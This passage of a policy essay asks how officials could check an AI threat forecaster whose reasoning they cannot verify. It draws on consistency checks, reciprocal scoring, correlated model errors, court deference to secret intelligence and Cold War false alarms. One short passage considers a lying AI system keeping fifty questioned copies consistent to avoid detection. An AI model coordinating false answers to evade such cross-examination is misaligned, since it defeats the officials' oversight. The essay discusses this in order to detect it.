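An explanation could help officials notice a bad forecast, or it could make them trust whatever they are told. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with science and logic questions in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In one experiment, they chose questions that students had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. When an AI gave reasons for the wrong answer in a conversation, 42% of the students gave up the right answer, compared with 17% when it only stated the wrong answer.

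Feedback helped students decide when to trust an adviser. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded only 21% of them, and one that had always been right persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% for the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% for the one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be chance. Threat forecasting is closer to the version without feedback, because after a seizure no one can see what would have happened without it.

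Officials with experts and several days might do better than students with five minutes. On the first question the students discussed, which they felt confident about, the AI changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. They could apparently tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent when they knew something about the subject. This advantage disappeared on questions where they had been unsure.

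Zhang and colleagues review research that supports the same conclusion. In a 2024 fact-checking study, AI explanations helped people work faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that AI assistance improves decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. A list of serial numbers and delivery dates would give officials something to check, but a fluent summary of why the laboratory is dangerous could leave them worse off than the 30% figure alone.

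### Consistency checks

Some tests need neither an explanation nor an outcome. For example, anyone can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance of a release and, when asked separately, an 80% chance of no release. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. A bettor could also exploit the mistake. By the system's own figures, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a release is worth 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if there isn't is worth 80 cents. A bettor who sold the system both tickets at those prices would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened, for a profit of 10 cents.

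In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing superhuman AI this way and found that GPT-4 contradicted itself on simple forecasting questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten rules. One is that an event cannot be more likely than something it requires. A laboratory cannot release a pathogen it never had, so a 30% chance of a release is inconsistent with a 20% chance that the laboratory will ever have it. Another is that the probability of *A*, multiplied by the probability of *B* if *A* happens, should equal the probability of both.

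They measured each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For an event and its opposite, if *p* is the stated chance that it happens and *r* is the chance implied by the answer to the opposite question, the violation is

−2 log(√(*pr*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))).

The score is zero when *p* and *r* match. They counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores about 0.01. The 30% and 80% in the example score 0.013, so they fail.

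This threshold is too loose for rare threats. If the system put the chance of a release at 0.1% and the chance of no release at 99%, the second answer would imply a 1% risk, ten times the first. The violation would be only 0.005, so the system would pass. Yet if a release is 500 times as bad as a seizure, officials would seize the laboratory at a 1% risk but not at 0.1%. They would need a stricter test that compares small probabilities by their ratio.

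OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the checks that compared an event with its opposite. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The check on multiplying probabilities predicted accuracy best, with a correlation between violations and Brier scores of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. The check on opposites was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because more capable models tend to be better at both.

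Consistent forecasts are not necessarily accurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks. The system's 30% and the analysts' 0.1% could each belong to a consistent set of beliefs, and then no consistency check could show which was right. Failing a check shows that something in the system's forecasts is wrong, but passing rules out only the kind of inconsistency that the check tests for.

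The checks may work better against a lying system if it cannot coordinate its answers. Barnes and Christiano used a form of *cross-examination* in which a debater's opponent could question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been said since. Officials could similarly ask fifty separate copies of the system about the laboratory's equipment, staff and suppliers. To avoid being caught, a lying system would need all fifty copies to give consistent answers, although copies of a capable system might each work out the same false story independently.

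### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, and is meant for questions whose answers will come too late or never. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, each team's best guess about the others is the most accurate answer it can find. The method suits a question such as "what would have happened if we hadn't seized the laboratory?", which no outcome can settle.

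*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. A later paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), proposes using the method for long-range risks and for judging how insightful an explanation is.

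Reciprocal scoring is a poor way to judge a forecaster that knows more than everybody else. If the other forecasters are analysts who say 0.1%, a system that reports 30% incurs a squared penalty of about 0.09, while one that copies them receives no penalty. The system would learn to hide the insight that officials wanted. Scoring it against equally capable systems removes that problem, but then the best answer is whatever the others will say. Similar systems could all report a shared prejudice, or name the laboratory they expect the others to name. Reciprocal scoring can reveal that a forecaster does not know what informed people think, but it cannot show that those people are right.

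### When several AIs agree

Officials might feel more confident if systems from three companies all gave about 30%, but that agreement is weaker evidence the more often the systems make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

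Averaging helps much less when errors are correlated. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with no shared bias, and the correlation between each pair is *r*, the average squared error of their mean forecast is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

times that of one forecaster. Three independent systems would cut the error by 67%. With a correlation of 0.77, three systems cut it by only 15%, and no number of them could cut it by more than 23%.

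The 0.77 probably overstates the extent to which the models share faults. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone counts as a shared error even if all the forecasts were reasonable. For example, two perfect forecasters of coin tosses would always say 50%, and their errors would have a correlation of 1. But some of the shared error was clearly avoidable. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, and Metaculus forecasters had a better Brier score than the best model (0.084 compared with 0.161).

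*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by studying wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, each of which has one right answer and several wrong ones. It reports that when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. This held for every pair on one leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on another. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models. The latter is a problem for officials, who would naturally consult the most accurate models.

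Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. If two systems read the same files and one gives an estimate of 30% while the other gives 0.5%, at least one is wrong, and officials have a reason to find out which facts the systems treat differently. If both give 30%, the estimate may be right, or the same planted document may have misled both systems.

### Would an explanation requirement discard true warnings?

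The main objection to requiring explanations is that people would reject true forecasts that are hard to explain and favour those that come with a persuasive story. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident on many more questions than they can answer with an argument that a layperson could verify. This gap will grow if AI systems come to know things through patterns that people have no concepts for.

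Good evidence supports the worry about persuasion. When Khan and colleagues made a single adviser more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the adviser's case for wrong answers improved more than its case for right ones. A government that acted only on convincing arguments would give developers a reason to train systems to be convincing. Debate reduces this danger, and in the same experiments more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But to use debate, officials would need an opponent at least as capable as the system. Evidence that officials can confirm, such as a pathogen in a freezer, is harder to fake because its existence doesn't depend on how well the system argues.

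Requiring such evidence would still lead to deaths in some cases. Suppose the system correctly gives each of 100 laboratories a 30% chance of a release, and inspectors could confirm incriminating evidence at 60% of the 30 dangerous laboratories and 10% of the 70 harmless ones. Seizing only those 25 laboratories would stop 18 releases, while seizing all 100 would stop the other 12 as well. The 75 laboratories left alone would each have a 16% risk, so the requirement does more harm than good if a release is more than about six times as bad as a seizure, as an engineered pandemic would easily be. Someone who fully trusts the system's 30% estimate cannot defend the requirement by comparing expected harms, though they might argue that detained people are owed reasons.

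The requirement makes more sense when officials doubt the system. The officials who started out 95% confident that it was honest had an estimate of 8.3% after the alarm. With the same rates of confirmable evidence, and assuming a dishonest system cannot plant any, their estimate rises to about 35% if inspectors find the evidence and falls to about 3.9% if they don't. When a release is 20 times as bad as a seizure, the action threshold is 5%, so the officials should seize the laboratory only if inspectors find the evidence. When a release is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, so they should seize it either way.

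## What does deference to classified intelligence show?

Long before AI forecasters existed, governments used force on grounds that outsiders could not check. An intelligence agency tells judges and lawmakers that a person or group is dangerous but keeps the evidence secret, and they often accept the claim. This deference is much like adopting the AI system's 30%, so its results are some of the best available evidence about where deference leads.

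### Why judges and lawmakers defer

Judges often defer because they think they lack expertise. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a law against helping certain foreign terrorist groups, even by training them to settle disputes peacefully. The majority thought courts were poorly equipped to draw conclusions about national security, and did not require the government to prove every link in its reasoning. Critics reply that judges routinely weigh expert evidence about medicine and engineering, and that experience does not guarantee accuracy, as the 2003 assessments of Iraq's weapons showed. An agency defending its own operation also has a stake in what the court concludes.

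Another reason for deference is that disclosure can expose an informant or a method of surveillance. But secrecy can also hide embarrassing mistakes. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a bomber that had been testing secret equipment, and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. An appeals court still rejected the families' claim of fraud in 2005, because the Air Force could reasonably have worried about revealing details of the bomber itself.

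Urgency can also justify deference. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges should defer heavily in emergencies, when delay is harmful and they are unlikely to improve on the government's decisions. This is a good argument for letting police enter the laboratory tonight without a full hearing, but a much weaker one for holding the staff for two years, because a judge could review their detention next week.

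The last common reason for deference is democratic accountability. Lord Hoffmann, a senior British judge, wrote shortly after the September 11 attacks that security decisions belong to "persons whom the people have elected and whom they can remove". Critics point out that voters cannot punish a mistake they never hear about. The people it harms may also be foreigners with no vote, or a minority too small to swing an election.

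Lawmakers also depend on the agencies they oversee for most of their information, and often only a few of them get a full briefing. A member who learns something alarming cannot tell voters or most colleagues. Blocking an operation is politically risky because the public may blame whoever blocked it if an attack follows.

Judges can accept a prediction and still reject what the government does about it. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one against the indefinite detention without trial of foreigners suspected of terrorism. All but one of the nine judges accepted the government's view that the country faced an emergency, though they had not examined the secret evidence. Lord Bingham gave the government's judgment great weight partly because it involved predicting what people around the world might do. The court ruled against the detentions largely because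 the government was not detaining British suspects who posed a similar threat. A judge could likewise accept the system's 30% forecast and ask why an inspection would not be enough.

### What the government left out of *Korematsu*

In 1942 the US Army began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, from the West Coast. A court convicted Fred Korematsu for staying. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three, accepting the military's claim that some of these people were disloyal and that nobody could quickly tell which.

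In his dissent, Justice Frank Murphy doubted that there had been too little time to judge people individually. He wrote that the removals were not finished until almost eleven months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, whereas British tribunals had examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians in six months and interned only 2,000.

Justice Robert Jackson, also dissenting, objected that no court had taken evidence on whether the orders were necessary. The judges had only the "unsworn, self-serving statement" of the general in charge, John DeWitt. Jackson did not think judges could review military decisions properly. He concluded that they should not approve orders they could not assess, because doing so would leave later governments a precedent lying around "like a loaded weapon".

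The government had evidence against DeWitt's claims. A naval intelligence officer, Kenneth Ringle, had estimated that only about 3% of Japanese Americans might be dangerous, and thought the navy already knew who most of those people were. DeWitt had also suggested that people on the coast were signalling to enemy ships by radio and lights, but the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had found nothing to support this. Two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, tried to alert the Court in a footnote to the government's brief. The War Department objected, and the final footnote was too vague to alert the Court.

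The researchers Peter Irons and Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the documents in the early 1980s. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1984, and in 2011 the acting solicitor general, Neal Katyal, publicly acknowledged his office's misconduct in the case. The contrary evidence was easy to understand, so seeing Ringle's estimate and the FBI's findings would have been enough for any judge to know that DeWitt's claims were in doubt.

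*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) concerned a presidential order restricting entry from eight countries, most of which had Muslim majorities. The government said the order followed a worldwide review of how well other countries shared information about travellers, but it did not disclose the resulting report. Opponents said the real motive was hostility to Muslims, and quoted President Trump's statements. The Supreme Court upheld the order five to four, mainly because the order could plausibly serve a security purpose.

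Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, noted that the report was only 17 pages long, which had emerged in another lawsuit. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that a page count reveals little about a report's substance. He was right, but the length was one of the few facts that anyone outside the government had about the report. Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was wrong when the Court decided it and had nothing to do with this case, while Sotomayor thought the majority was repeating the logic of *Korematsu*. The cases do differ, since judges have traditionally given the government much more freedom to exclude foreigners than to remove citizens from their homes. No disclosure like the one in *Korematsu* has shown that the government hid contrary intelligence, but the Court's test did not require the judges to check whether it had.

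### The strikes on alleged drug boats

Since 2 September 2025, the US military has been destroying boats it says are smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted at least 81 vessels destroyed by 1 December 2026. News organizations' death tolls differ slightly. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reported at least 248 deaths after another strike on 5 December.

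The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels it has designated as terrorist organizations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in September 2025 that stopping boats and seizing drugs doesn't work, because cartels expect to lose about 2% of their cargo and treat the loss as a business cost. CBS News' *U.S. destroys another alleged drug boat as Rubio defends deadly strikes* (2026) reported that he was still defending the strikes a year later and compared the cartels to a cancer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the strikes are lawful under US and international law. Pentagon press secretary Kingsley Wilson said in December 2025 that everyone killed on the boats was a "narcoterrorist" and that "our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are".

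Officials have reportedly been less certain in private. The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It "Absolutely" Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* cites seven government officials who said the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said briefers told her they only needed to show a connection to a designated group or an affiliate. The public and private accounts could both be honest if the intelligence was about boats and networks rather than individuals, but Wilson's claim was about every person aboard.

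Isacson and Walsh (2026), of the human rights group WOLA, make the fullest case against the strikes in *Killing Spree*. They consider the strikes murder. According to press reports they cite, the targeting order requires "reasonable certainty" that the men aboard belong to or are affiliated with a listed group. The Obama administration used a higher standard, "near certainty", for some drone strikes. Jacobs said that an affiliate could be three steps removed from a member. In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine revealed that evidence of drugs on the boat was not among the three criteria for a strike.

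ABC News' *Kaine says US boat strikes likely killed people 'not involved in narcotrafficking'* (2026) reports that Kaine, a Democrat who had read the president's order, went further in a letter to the White House. He wrote that the military had killed people who did not meet even the order's own criteria. He could not name the listed groups because the list is classified, and he noted that the secrecy also keeps the groups from knowing they are targets. Someone who fears being on the list therefore cannot contest it.

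The release of survivors could mean that the evidence against them was weak, or that it was strong and officials wanted to protect it. US forces rescued three people from boats they had struck, sent them to other countries and did not charge them. Ecuadorian officials said they released one man because the United States had given them no evidence for holding him. Representative Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told briefers that they apparently needed less evidence to kill someone than to detain him. But a former drug enforcement agent offered another explanation, that a trial would force the military to reveal its sources and methods.

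The administration briefed Congress, but lawmakers disagreed about how much they had learned. Axios' *Dems rage at "unsatisfactory" Trump briefing on drug boat strikes* describes an October 2025 session at which officials could not answer legal questions because no lawyers had come. The White House replied that it had held nine bipartisan briefings. *Rubio, Hegseth brief lawmakers on boat strikes as frustration grows* (Grisales, 2025) reports that about a dozen Republican senators attended another briefing without any Democrats, and that the Senate rejected a measure to limit the strikes, 51 to 48. The House rejected a similar measure in December.

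Lawmakers who watched the same secret video of the first attack, in which US forces killed two survivors with a follow-up strike, drew different conclusions. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said he saw men "trying to flip a boat loaded with drugs" and rejoin the fight, as quoted in PBS News' *Pentagon leaders brief lawmakers on U.S. boat strikes, fueling debate over legality*. A critic told the same programme that the boat was nearly submerged and the men had no means of communication. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, had no doubt that the men had been running drugs but thought they were about to die, according to PBS News' *Sen. Cotton says he has no objection to releasing video of strike*. Seeing the evidence therefore settled for Himes whether the men had been running drugs, but it did not settle the disagreement over whether the survivors were still a threat.

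Coast Guard boardings provide a rough track record for intelligence about drug boats. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, the Coast Guard found no contraband on about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion of carrying it. If the military's strikes had the same error rate, about 16 of the 81 destroyed vessels would have had no drugs aboard, and at an average of three deaths per vessel, about 50 people would have died on them. The military may choose its targets more carefully than the Coast Guard, or less carefully. An empty boat could also belong to smugglers who had already delivered or dumped their cargo, and a boat carrying drugs might have passengers who knew nothing about them. Boarding the boats would settle many of these questions, but a missile strike usually destroys the evidence.

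Even the legal argument for the strikes is secret. In September 2026 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, ordered the government to give him the Justice Department's memo on the strikes so that he could decide whether to release it. According to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), he rejected two of the government's grounds for withholding the memo and asked for more information about a third. The two sides were still arguing over the third ground by 21 November, as Kalmbacher reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC* (2026). Publishing the memo would show why the government thinks it can legally kill members of these groups, but might not show whether any of the people killed were members.

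### Letting someone else check

Some countries let someone outside the government test secret evidence. Britain created *special advocates* in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a man facing deportation on security grounds had been denied a proper chance to challenge his detention. A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret evidence, argues for more of it to be disclosed, and represents the suspect's interests in hearings the suspect cannot attend.

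The main weakness is that once the advocate has read the secret evidence, he or she generally cannot discuss the case with the suspect without permission. Suppose an informant says the suspect attended a meeting in Leeds on 3 May. The suspect may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate cannot ask him where he was, and the suspect does not know that the date matters.

Judges have tried to reduce this problem by requiring the government to disclose the *gist* of its case. *AF v Home Secretary* (2009) concerned men under *control orders*, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a trial. The House of Lords held that each man must learn enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions, even if the details and sources stayed secret. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because the European Court of Human Rights had left him no choice, and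 he warned that the rule might destroy the control order system. The government later revoked AF's order rather than make the disclosure. The rule therefore freed him from years of restrictions that he had no fair way to contest, but it made the public less safe if he was dangerous.

The European Union's top court went further in *Kadi II* (2013). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The court ruled that judges must check whether evidence supports at least one reason that would justify the sanctions by itself. If the authorities refuse to show the judges their evidence, the judges must decide without it. Kadi won because nobody had produced evidence for the allegations he denied. By then the UN had removed him from its list, more than a decade after adding him.

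Both rulings would be hard to satisfy with the AI system's forecast. Telling the laboratory's staff that "the system puts the risk at 30%" would give them no specific claim to answer. A forecast that combined 1,000 faint signals might be unable to pass the *Kadi II* test, because officials could have good evidence for every signal even though no single signal justified a seizure. A court could change the test to consider the signals together, but judges could not check how the system had weighed them.

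Special advocates have caught mistakes. In 2006 an advocate who happened to be working on two British cases noticed that the government had relied on inconsistent accounts of the same false passport. Canada introduced special advocates in 2008. The following year its government withdrew secret evidence against Adil Charkaoui, a suspected al-Qaeda member, rather than obey an order to disclose it. The government conceded that the remaining evidence was not enough, and a judge quashed the case.

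But in 2011, 57 special advocates told the British government that secret hearings were inherently unfair and opposed extending them to ordinary civil cases. They complained that they could rarely call their own evidence to answer the government's. Parliament extended the hearings anyway in 2013, and in 2022 an official review by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley recommended giving special advocates better support. Nobody can say how often these procedures reach the right answer, because that would require knowing which suspects were dangerous.

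A judge with a security clearance may achieve less without an opponent to challenge the government. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists rejected only 11 of more than 33,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. The court was less deferential than this figure suggests, because officials often revised or withdrew applications that judges questioned. But the judges depended on officials to disclose facts that weakened the government's case. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the judges had approved.

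### Secret forecasters can have track records

Courts usually ask whether the evidence in a particular case is good enough. They could also ask how often the intelligence agency has been right before. An auditor with clearance could answer that without exposing any sources by scoring the agency's past forecasts and publishing only the results.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from reports by a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. They could do this because the unit's analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, which most agencies do not do.

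The forecasts were very good, with good calibration and a resolution about three-quarters of the maximum possible. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The main fault was underconfidence. Events that analysts considered likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100% corrected much of this, so a reader who knew of this tendency could have improved on the unit's forecasts without seeing its sources.

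The underconfidence was greater for forecasts that mattered more to policy. An analyst may reasonably fear that a confident miss on an important question will end her career. Underconfidence is the opposite of the exaggeration that critics of secret threat claims usually worry about. But the forecasts were mostly about political and military developments in other countries, and the analysts were not asking anyone to approve a raid. An agency that wants permission to use force has more reason to exaggerate, so its record on routine forecasts might not apply to those requests.

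Mandel and Barnes again found considerable forecasting skill in a 2018 follow-up, but that skill may not come from access to secrets. In 2015, Seth Goldstein and colleagues found that the best combined forecasts of volunteers in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, who had no classified information, were about a third more accurate than those of a prediction market open only to US intelligence staff. Arb Research, a consultancy, later attributed much of the difference to a better method of combining the volunteers' forecasts.

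Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared the same kind of classified market with intelligence reports and found that the market was more accurate. But the reports seldom gave numbers, so analysts had to estimate the probabilities that the writers had in mind. Mandel replied that it was too soon to conclude that the market was better, since some of the error could have come from the analysts' estimates. An agency that wants credit for its accuracy should therefore state its probabilities in numbers from the start, as an AI system would already do.

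### From secret files to opaque reasoning

When evidence is secret, the government can usually make it checkable by letting someone read it. Ennis and Burling found the problems in DeWitt's report because they had clearance and could understand what the FBI had written. Special advocates, the gist rule and *Kadi II* all rely on a reader who can recognize a weak case. But if an AI's forecast rests on reasoning beyond human ability, people could not check it this way even with full access.

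In other ways an AI system is easier to test than an agency. Officials can put the same question to a fresh copy of the system as often as they like, whereas an agency's staff remember their first answer and may want to defend it. If DeWitt's report had come from an AI system, the Justice Department could have removed the signalling claims and asked for a new estimate of the danger, or asked for the same estimate about German Americans.

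A court could appoint a special advocate to run such tests on behalf of the laboratory's staff, using a frozen copy of the system and the secret files. If the forecast fell sharply without one informant's report, the judge could investigate that informant. If it stayed near 30% whichever document the advocate removed, the result would rule out a single planted or mistaken document as the cause, but it would not explain the forecast.

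The government would have to cooperate, and it might refuse. It could classify the system, its track record and every test result, just as it has classified the criteria for the boat strikes. The judge would then have only the officials' assurance that the system was reliable, and would know as little about its reliability as the Supreme Court knew about DeWitt's in 1944.

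## What has happened when people relied on machine warnings of attack or collision?

General DeWitt's claims came from people, but the warnings in this section came from machines. In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main security and intelligence agency, began using a computer to warn of an attack. Missile warning centres and airliner crews have had far more practice relying on machine warnings.

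### VRYAN and its built-in premise

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret report to the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest account of the KGB's computer model. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It measured the "correlation of forces", Soviet strategists' term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power.

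VRYAN's database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received monthly reports.

The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, would have a comfortable margin at 70, and would be dangerously inferior below 40. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage also mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of that point. Some of the experts hoped at first that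 technological progress would raise the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

The analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a measure of Soviet strength as a warning of war. A weaker Soviet economy would lower the score even if nobody in Washington was considering an attack. The score of 45 could have been an accurate measure of Soviet power without giving the Politburo any information about American intentions.

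More data could make the score more precise, but it could not test the premise. The KGB could test the premise against history, which offered some reason to doubt it. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union for years afterwards, yet it did not attack. An AI forecaster could learn a similar premise from its data, such as that secretive laboratories are dangerous, and officials might never find out because nobody had written it down.

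Even the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, seems to have had doubts. In 1981 he told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought they wanted superiority so they could checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong.

The Advisory Board could not tell how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo. The model was apparently not tied to military plans, and the board found no evidence that Soviet leaders had based contingency plans on VRYAN's results. But the board suspected that a model quantifying a confusing situation would appeal to them, since almost all had trained as engineers.

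### Operation RYaN and the doubts about the war scare

From 1981, the KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike, an effort known as Operation RYaN. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces East German files that include a catalogue of 292 indicators. Some were sensible, such as activity at missile bases, but the list also included unusual activity in the White House car park and the mass slaughter of cattle.

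Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the operation a "vicious circle". Officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and the reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Agreement between the reports and Moscow's fears was weak evidence of danger, because the fears had helped to produce the reports. A KGB deputy director told the East Germans in 1984 that he worried about being deceived by the indicators. The files do not show how many indicators would have counted as a warning.

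The fear of war is most often linked to Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that simulated a shift from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified records, agrees that the fear was real and reached the Politburo. It found no evidence, however, that a Soviet launch was imminent.

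The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike during the exercise. He shows that RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief had told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about it "have yet to be taken", and the list of indicators was not final until 1986. Miles also notes that most accounts claiming war was close depend on Gordievsky. The historians Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and Beatrice Heuser also doubt that it was.

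American intelligence officials also disagreed about whether the Soviets were really afraid. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) quotes Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, who came to believe that the Soviets had thought the situation very dangerous. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis, thought they were "just rattling their pots and pans". Jones thinks the Soviets were partly afraid and partly posturing.

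Miles and the board may partly be describing different things. Miles's best evidence concerns the unfinished indicator system, while the board describes a model of relative strength that was already producing monthly reports. In either case, there is little evidence that a number from a computer brought the Soviet Union close to war. VRYAN is a much better example of how a premise can produce a warning than of how leaders respond to one.

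Leonard Perroots, an intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert during Able Archer and advised against raising the American alert in response. The Advisory Board thought this was the right decision, but that the officers had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the Soviet activity might mean. Soviet observers could have taken a raised American alert as further evidence of an attack.

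### False missile alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

The officers who watched for Soviet missiles had a lot of practice with false signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 1,544 routine conferences between command posts in 1979, plus 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to the next level of conference, which brought in more senior officers. None led to the highest level, which would have included the president.

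On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The data were simulated and had somehow passed from a software test into the live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning did not look like a local fault because it appeared at four command posts. All four were showing the same simulated data, so their agreement was no evidence of an attack.

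Missile crews went on high alert and fighters took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, officers took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm any missiles. NORAD's commander, James Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the precise failure.

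*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr, 2012) retells Gates's story of a false warning that almost reached the president. An aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. President Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The aide called again one minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, and said that other warning systems had detected nothing. Burr places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to the false alarm of 3 June 1980.

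On that night in June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines and soon afterwards showed 200. Within about two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, but submarine missiles could have arrived sooner.

The officers could check the displays against data that the satellites and some radars sent directly to the command posts, and this data showed no missiles. The numbers on the displays also differed between command posts and did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack. Within minutes, everyone had concluded that the warning was false. The incident still lasted about half an hour, and a command plane in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

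A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm on 3 June. NORAD constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Engineers changed the software to catch the error, but according to the U.S. Department of Defense, the change did not immediately identify it when it recurred on 6 June. Bomber crews started their engines again that day.

Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD could not see what its equipment was sending to the other command posts. NORAD later added a display of these outgoing messages and stopped using test messages that looked like attack reports. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

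On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles (UPI, 2019). Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen, and that he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

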